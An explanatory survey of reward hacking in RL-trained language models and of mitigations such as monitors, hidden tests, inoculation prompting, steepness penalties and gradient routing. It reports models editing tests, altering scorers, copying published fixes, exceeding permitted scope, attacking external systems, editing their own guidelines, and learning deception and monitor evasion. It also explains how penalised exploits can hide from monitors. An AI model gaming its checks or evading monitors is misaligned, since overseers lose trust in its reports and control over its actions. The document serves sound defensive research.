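Shortcuts that work across many tasks can spread. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained coding agents to fix real bugs in public software. A test suite scored only the final code, so an agent could also pass by finding and copying the published fix. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the environment and cut network access for tasks that did not need it.

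An automated review compared different shortcuts with an overall pass rate of 60%. Agents that interfered with the program running the tests passed only 41% of the time, so tampering no longer seemed to pay. Those that found a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time, though they did this in only 4% of runs. If this difference held on every task, the natural gradient above would bring copying from 4% to half of all runs in about 240 steps. (The real difference within a task could be larger or smaller, since agents may look for solutions mainly when they are stuck.)

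In a longer run without monitoring, the pass rate stayed high while a growing share of passes relied on detected shortcuts. That share rose sharply late in training. The pattern in this real training run matches the table above.

### How often finished models game their tests

A model's score on an evaluation after training doesn't change its parameters, so a model that games the evaluation probably learned to do so earlier. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and it eventually occurred in every run of one task. In some runs, o3 altered the scorer or copied an answer the scorer had already computed.

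METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench more often than HCAST because it could read the whole scoring program, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder. To find cases, METR inspected unusually high scores on RE-Bench and had another model read the HCAST runs, then checked the flagged runs by hand. In a comparison on an older model, each method missed cases that the other found, so the true rates may be higher.

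Gaming is usually hard to distinguish from a clever solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version they altered a single expected result, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions if the tests contradicted them, so any pass had to involve gaming.

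Among tasks with one altered result, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of those involving large, real programs but only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems. On the large programs with conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite explicit instructions not to. OpenAI's models also used subtler methods, such as code that recognised a particular test. None of these tasks could be passed honestly, so the rates are much higher than those to expect in ordinary work.

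Newer models have not shown a simple trend in gaming. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives April 2026 rates of gaming on impossible coding problems. The rate was 37.5% for Mythos Preview and 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt against gaming, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. In June, METR (2026) detected more gaming by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

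GPT-5.6 Sol's gaming made its ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was 11 hours when METR counted gamed runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it reviewed tried to break the rules of cybersecurity tests at least sometimes. It found no clear link between cheating and ability. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, also finds mixed evidence on the link with ability. Differences in training probably matter more, as AISI suggests.

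### What else changes in a model that learns to game

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model trained on gamed tests learns only those particular tricks or something broader, such as pursuing a high score against its instructions. As Rogero summarises their results, learning to game drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have missed it.

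The effect probably differs between kinds of false pass. Zhang's models wrote programs with ordinary bugs that happened to pass the tests, and showed no sign of trying to cheat. Zhang did not test for wider effects, but notes that these programs lack the cheating that, in MacDiarmid and colleagues' account, connects gaming with other misbehaviour.

Rogero describes a second study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, that tested more directly what a model had learned to pursue. The researchers fine-tuned o3 on different statements about what users and graders prefer, then gave it cases where those preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and more so in later stages of its training.

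Gaming can also spread beyond the test. A setup mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept looking for a workaround and ran code on an external internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. The models had earlier exploited an internal OpenAI system for over two months. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and continued training, but the models soon found another way to use the same system.

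OpenAI later built an evaluation to test whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Stricter tests and hidden tests

Adding tests is the most obvious fix. It removed the inflated reward in Zhang's experiment but added little ability, at least in small models. More tests also can't help if the agent can alter the program that runs them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long programming projects, therefore treats the agent's code as possibly malicious. Its graders rebuild the program from source, run it without permission to read the expected results or write the score, and give zero if fewer tests run than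 they should. The developers also attacked their own graders to find remaining gaps.

Some faulty tests reject correct programs. The Qwen Team found tests that checked something unrelated to the task or required a spelling mistake in the output. They used another model to filter out tasks with such tests, and the trained agents then did better on two of three benchmarks and about as well on the third. The filter should also reduce gaming, because it removes tasks where only an exploit can get the largest reinforcement from GRPO, but the team did not measure this.

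Hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero in *ImpossibleBench*, but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. The near-zero rate follows partly from the design, since a model without access to an altered test has no information about which wrong result would pass it. Hidden tests would not stop an agent from copying a published fix, because a correct fix passes them. Agents may also try to uncover hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did through its intermediate submissions in METR's evaluation. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved normal performance and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it did not stop subtler methods.

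### Penalising the shortcuts that a monitor finds

The Qwen Team also used a monitor to check each run's commands, edits and network use, and reduced the reward for suspicious steps. After each period of training, a reviewing model looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three programming benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
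| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passes with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Other passes | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at that number would have rejected the better model. However, the same monitor supplied both the penalties and the measurements, so any shortcuts the agents learned that it could not detect would count as clean passes.

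We can see how this could happen by adding a monitor to the 66-step example. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of exploits and gives them zero reward, the exploit earns $1-d$ on average and still spreads unless $d$ exceeds 70%. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 42% to 65% of gaming on large programs. The exploit would still reach half of all samples after about 160 steps at 42% and 920 steps at 65%. A larger penalty would stop it, but a variant that the monitor never catches would still spread in 66 steps.

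METR warned in 2025 that penalising exploits could lead models to hide them better, citing work by OpenAI in which this sometimes happened. It recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program so that it no longer rewards them, hidden or not. This is safer but slower, because someone has to understand and repair every fault.

### Changing the instructions

Developers can also tell a model not to game its tests. The effect depends on the model and the wording. METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts on a task it usually gamed. It gamed the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack and 95% when asked to use only intended methods. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

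Zhong and colleagues got much larger effects on some tasks with conflicting tests:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Large programs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Large programs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
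| Option to stop and ask for a person | Large programs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Large programs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict prompt told models to stop and explain any faulty test, whereas METR's prompts only prohibited gaming. Giving models an acceptable way to leave an impossible task therefore seems to help more than prohibiting gaming, although the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

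In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that gaming is acceptable. A model that games the tests is then following its instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces disobedience along with the exploit. Rogero reports that this worked better against the wider effects than other methods, but that the reason it works is poorly understood. Later research found gaps, and the technique's developers recommend it only alongside other protections. Because the faulty reward stays in place, the model still learns the exploit instead of the intended skill.

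Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave includes a similar passage, which allows unintended strategies in faulty training environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this model was far more likely than any other to edit that passage.

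## Penalties on steepness and their finite-difference estimate, 2021 to 2026

Like a change of instructions, a penalty on steepness leaves a faulty reward in place, but it is meant to keep training away from the maxima where the fault does most damage. The idea is that many exploits depend on exact details, such as a string of symbols that confuses a judge, so their scores should drop quickly when the model changes slightly. Evolution strategies may avoid such sharp maxima because they average over random perturbations. Gradient-based training can instead subtract a multiple of the squared gradient norm (the length of the gradient) from the objective. Researchers first studied this penalty in supervised learning, hoping it would make models more accurate on new examples.

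### The penalty hidden in ordinary gradient descent

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent already contains a weak version of the penalty. Let $L$ be the loss to be minimised, $g$ its gradient, $H$ its Hessian and $\eta$ the step length. With infinitely short steps, the parameters $\theta$ would move along a smooth path with velocity $-g$. The gradient changes along the way, so after time $\eta$ the path reaches approximately

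$$\theta - \eta g + \tfrac12 \eta^2 H g .$$

Gradient descent uses the old gradient for the whole step and lands at $\theta - \eta g$. To the same accuracy, that is where the smooth path would lead for a different loss,

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2 ,$$

because the gradient of the added term is $\tfrac12 \eta H g$, which cancels the discrepancy. For example, with $L = \tfrac12 x^2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, one step from $x = 1$ lands at 0.9. The smooth path for $L$ reaches 0.905, and the one for $\tilde L$ reaches 0.9003.

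Longer steps therefore penalise steepness more. This supports Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that long steps led gradient descent to flat solutions in their fine-tuning of RoBERTa. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same modified loss and extends the analysis to training on random batches of data. Steps that are too long make training unstable, so Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with a weight they could choose freely.

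### Two gradients in place of a Hessian

An explicit penalty changes the loss to $L + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \nabla L\rVert^2$, where $\gamma$ is its weight. To follow the gradient of this sum, the optimiser needs the slope of the penalty in each direction:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac12\sum_j g_j^2 = \sum_j \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial \theta_i}\, g_j = (Hg)_i .$$

For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to compute. But only the product $Hg$ is needed, which describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction of $g$. A finite difference can measure that change:

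$$\frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon g) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\varepsilon} \approx Hg .$$

For $L = x^4/4$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is 1 and $Hg$ is 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gradient at 1.1 is 1.331, so the finite-difference estimate of $Hg$ is $(1.331 - 1)/0.1 = 3.31$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimate is 3.03.

Writing $g'$ for the gradient at the shifted point, the full update is

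$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g' - g)\right].$$

If $\gamma = \varepsilon$, the original gradient cancels and only $g'$ remains. The optimiser moves slightly uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it at its starting point. This is essentially sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a 2021 method that fixes the length of the uphill move.

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, compared this estimate with differentiating the gradient exactly. In a network with $\ell$ layers, an ordinary gradient takes about $3\ell$ matrix multiplications, the finite difference $6\ell$ and the exact method $9\ell$. The finite difference also needs less memory than the exact method, and it produced better image classifiers. A fairly wide shift ($\varepsilon$ around 0.1) worked best. A wide shift measures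 the average curvature along a line instead of the curvature at one point, so it detects steepness a little further away. Very small shifts made the computation numerically unstable.

### The spike again

In one dimension, we can see exactly what the penalty does to a false maximum. For a proxy $J$ to be maximised, the penalised objective is $J - \frac{\gamma}{2}(J')^2$, and its slope is

$$J'\,(1 - \gamma J'') .$$

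The uphill direction reverses wherever the slope increases so fast that $J''$ exceeds $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, that limit is 100. On the honest hill, which has height 1 and width 1, $J''$ never exceeds 0.45, so the optimiser climbs it as before. On the flank of the false spike, which has height 3 and width 0.05, $J''$ reaches 535. An optimiser that approaches the spike in short steps stops about 0.15 from its centre, where the proxy has risen to only 0.03.

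The gradient is zero at the tip of the spike, so the penalty is zero too, and the tip keeps its full height of 3. An optimiser that jumps there in one long step will stay. Random smoothing, by contrast, lowers the tip. The penalty also doesn't stop the optimiser from climbing a false hill of height 3 and width 1, where $J''$ is at most 1.3. Barrett and Dherin similarly noted that the hidden penalty doesn't help gradient descent escape from local minima, and that a loss can have minima that are all equally flat.

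### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the penalty to language models. They argue that the penalty steers training towards behaviour for which the proxy is accurate. Their three-step argument replaces the language model with a simpler policy whose actions are points in a continuous space. The policy chooses each action by adding Gaussian noise $Z$ of fixed spread to an average action.

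The argument starts from the finding in supervised learning that the steepness penalty favours flat maxima. At a flat maximum, no parameter change up to a certain size lowers the average proxy reward by more than a small amount $\hat L$.

Next, they connect parameters to actions. Suppose that parameter changes of this size can move the average action a distance $D$ in any direction, and that the proxy's slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The slope at the average action is then at most

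$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z \rVert .$$

Two actions within $\delta$ of each other can therefore differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward only if at least one is further than $(K/\delta - G)/\beta$ from the average action. Actions are seldom that far from the average if the noise is small.

Finally, they assume that the true reward changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. The true rewards of the two actions then differ by at most $M\delta$. If the proxy puts them further apart than that, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Let $P$ be the probability that the policy produces such a pair, and let $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which converts a difference in reward into the probability that a judge prefers the better action. The proxy's average error in predicting these preferences then exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

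$$2\,\bigl[s(K) - s(M\delta)\bigr]^2 P .$$

Under this bound, sharp differences imply errors, but a flat proxy can still be wrong. For example, a proxy that gives every action the same reward is perfectly flat but useless. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could even cause gaming if a proxy had flat but incorrect maxima, although they did not observe this. Such maxima are likely when a formula omits something. In Pan and colleagues' highway task, a car that waited on the ramp would probably keep its high score if it waited slightly differently.

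The assumptions also fit language models poorly. Text is discrete, so someone has to define the distance between two answers, and Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it by meaning. Even then, problems with an exact answer violate the smoothness assumption, because if the answer is 42, then 43 scores zero, however close it is. The theorem can't explain a benefit on such problems, but the penalty might still help because it acts on the model's parameters. A model that calculates reliably can keep its accuracy when its parameters change slightly, even if every wrong answer scores zero.

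### Moving the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues first looked for the link between steepness and accuracy in reference resets, the periodic replacement of the KL penalty's reference policy that DeepSeek also used. If training reaches the best policy in each period, every period multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the KL weight. After $k$ periods,

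$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta} .$$

This is also the best policy for a fixed reference and a penalty weight of $\beta/k$, so in theory a weaker penalty should achieve everything that resets can.

In practice, resets clearly helped three of the four models tested on summarising Reddit posts. The proxy was a learned reward model, and a larger reward model stood in for the true objective. With a KL weight of 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, a model with 1 billion parameters reached about the same proxy score after 1,200 steps as with a weight of 0.06 and no resets, but its true score was much higher. By the larger reward model's scores, its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for ordinary GRPO. The fourth model scored 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

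After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm, the proxy's error and the model's sensitivity to random parameter changes all fell. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets work through the hidden penalty in gradient descent, provided training continues after the reward levels off.

The evidence that this is the cause is weaker. Ackermann and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) proves that Adam's hidden term uses a different measure of the gradient's size and typically hinders reducing it. Ackermann and colleagues also tried weakening the KL penalty on the same schedule without moving the reference, which beat a constant weight but did worse than the resets. They attribute the difference to the reset penalty keeping the model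 near the good region it had just found, which has little to do with flatness.

### Rule-based rewards and a judge

They then added the penalty explicitly and dropped the KL penalty. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the hand-written reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for the answer's form, such as being a whole number between the right tags. In other runs, a prompted 1.5-billion-parameter language model replaced the rule for correctness. It was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

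| Parameters and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Steepness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gaming was severe only with the judge. Without a penalty, models learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell. The steepness penalty prevented most of this and beat the KL penalty by 12 to 17 points. Only the smaller model's results are averaged over three runs, so the larger model's collapse to 1.9% may not be typical.

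With the rule, the steepness penalty gained only 3 to 4 points over no penalty. The unpenalised model followed the format slightly better but solved fewer problems, which Ackermann and colleagues describe as a kind of reward hacking. The formula makes this likely, since a wrong answer in perfect format earns 3 of the 5 points. Giving less weight to format would be a simpler remedy, but they did not report trying it. They tuned neither penalty's weight for these tasks, which limits the comparison with the KL penalty. A weaker KL penalty might have done better than 44.2%.

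On MATH, a harder set of problems, training with a rule-based reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.3% to 54.8% without a penalty and to 57.6% with the steepness penalty. The next table groups the test problems by how often the model solved that type before training.

| Accuracy before training | No penalty, step 250 | No penalty, step 1,000 | Steepness penalty, step 250 | Steepness penalty, step 1,000 |
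|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the unpenalised model gamed the reward by concentrating on easy problems. Gaming of that kind should raise the reward, but accuracy fell in four groups and rose by only 0.9 points in the fifth. The reward on the training problems may still have risen, either because the model memorised them or because the formula awarded as much as one extra point for features such as numbered lists and the word "First". The table alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause was gaming, overfitting or unstable training.

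They also tested the steepness penalty with learned reward models on general instructions, where they used their largest model, with 3 billion parameters. With the penalty, its answers beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% under a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

### The added computation

On MATH, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds on eight processors. The steepness penalty increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, which lengthened each step by only about 1%. Using a smaller judge can offset this extra time. On GSM8K, 84 minutes of training with the penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge reached about the same accuracy as 88 minutes of unpenalised training with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

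The penalty adds little computation because the program uses the same answers to compute both gradients. The parameters affect the average reward by changing which answers the model gives, and at the shifted point the model would give slightly different ones. Reusing the old answers ignores this part of the change in the gradient, so the estimate does not exactly match the steepness in the theory. Generating new answers would fix this but almost double the running time.

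In a test on the summarising task, reusing the old answers without correction won 58.4% of comparisons at its best setting. Generating new answers won 53.0%, and reweighting the old answers to correct for the shift won 54.6%. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that new answers made the gradient noisier. Each setting was run only once, so the differences could also be due to chance, but the test shows no sign that a more accurate estimate of steepness works better.

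### The gradient norm as a warning sign

When the 0.5-billion-parameter model began to game its judge, the gradient norm rose as true accuracy fell. A designer can monitor the gradient norm without knowing the true objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists spikes in the gradient norm among five signals that can appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. It treats the spikes as a sign that training is about to become unstable, which can happen without gaming.

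The earlier example, in which an exploit takes 66 steps to reach half of all samples, shows why the norm is ambiguous. The exploit passes every test and honest attempts pass 30%. If one adjustable score controls the exploit's share $p$, the gradient of the pass rate is $0.7\,p(1-p)$. It grows 25-fold, from 0.007 to 0.175, as the share rises from 1% to 51%, then falls to 0.05 when the share reaches 92%. A new, honest method of solving problems would produce the same curve. A low norm doesn't prove safety either, because the norm is also low when the exploit accounts for every sample.

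The same example casts doubt on whether the penalty is strong enough. The second derivative here is at most 0.067, so $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 15 to stop the exploit from spreading, whereas the experiments on mathematics used 0.001. In a network, a small change in many parameters can change an exploit's share much more than it does here, which makes the penalty more effective, but whether it is effective enough depends on the exploit.

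The gradient's direction may be more informative than its length. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient that would make a model more likely to repeat a given answer, compress it and scale it to length 1. They sort these vectors into two clusters, then inspect 16 answers from each to decide which cluster contains the gaming. In tests on mathematics problems with answers hidden in the prompts, this method detected gaming before it became common, and earlier than methods that read or truncate the model's reasoning. It became less accurate once gaming accounted for more than 90% of answers, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

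### Tests by other teams

There seems to be no published test of the steepness penalty against gaming in a model with more than 3 billion parameters. The closest independent work, *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026), concerns accuracy and variety. It applied SAM steps periodically while training models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with rule-based rewards. For the 3-billion-parameter model, single-attempt accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 18.5% for ordinary GRPO, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 59.4% to 61.4%. On programming problems, single-attempt accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.5%, and success within 256 attempts rose from 85.6% to 89.6%.

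They confirmed that their method found flatter solutions, with small random changes to the parameters raising the loss by 0.06 instead of 0.44. This flatness did not bring the gain in single-attempt accuracy that Ackermann and colleagues found on MATH, though the models and settings differed.

Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, instead reduced the gradient norm by giving less weight to pieces of text the model was unsure about. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 42% to 63%. Neither team measured gaming, so the claim that flatness prevents it still rests mainly on Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

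### Confining an exploit to removable parameters

Gradient routing doesn't require exploits to be sharp. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of neurons to a language model and train only those. When a monitor flags an answer as gaming the reward, the update changes only one set, which the developers delete after training. Other answers update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it.

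They tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles, where the model could rewrite the test that checked its solution. The monitor recognised only tests that always passed. When they penalised flagged answers, the model instead removed a rule from the test in about 26% of answers. With gradient routing, the full model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of answers, but almost all gaming disappeared after the deletion, including the kinds the monitor could not detect. The remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

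The method still needs a monitor that catches some of the gaming, and the removable neurons must generalise from those cases to the ones it misses. Useful skills can also end up in these neurons and be lost when they are removed. In a larger test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained gaming. The model then gamed none of 99 new tasks, even when told to, but this was a single training run on fixed examples, without reinforcement learning.
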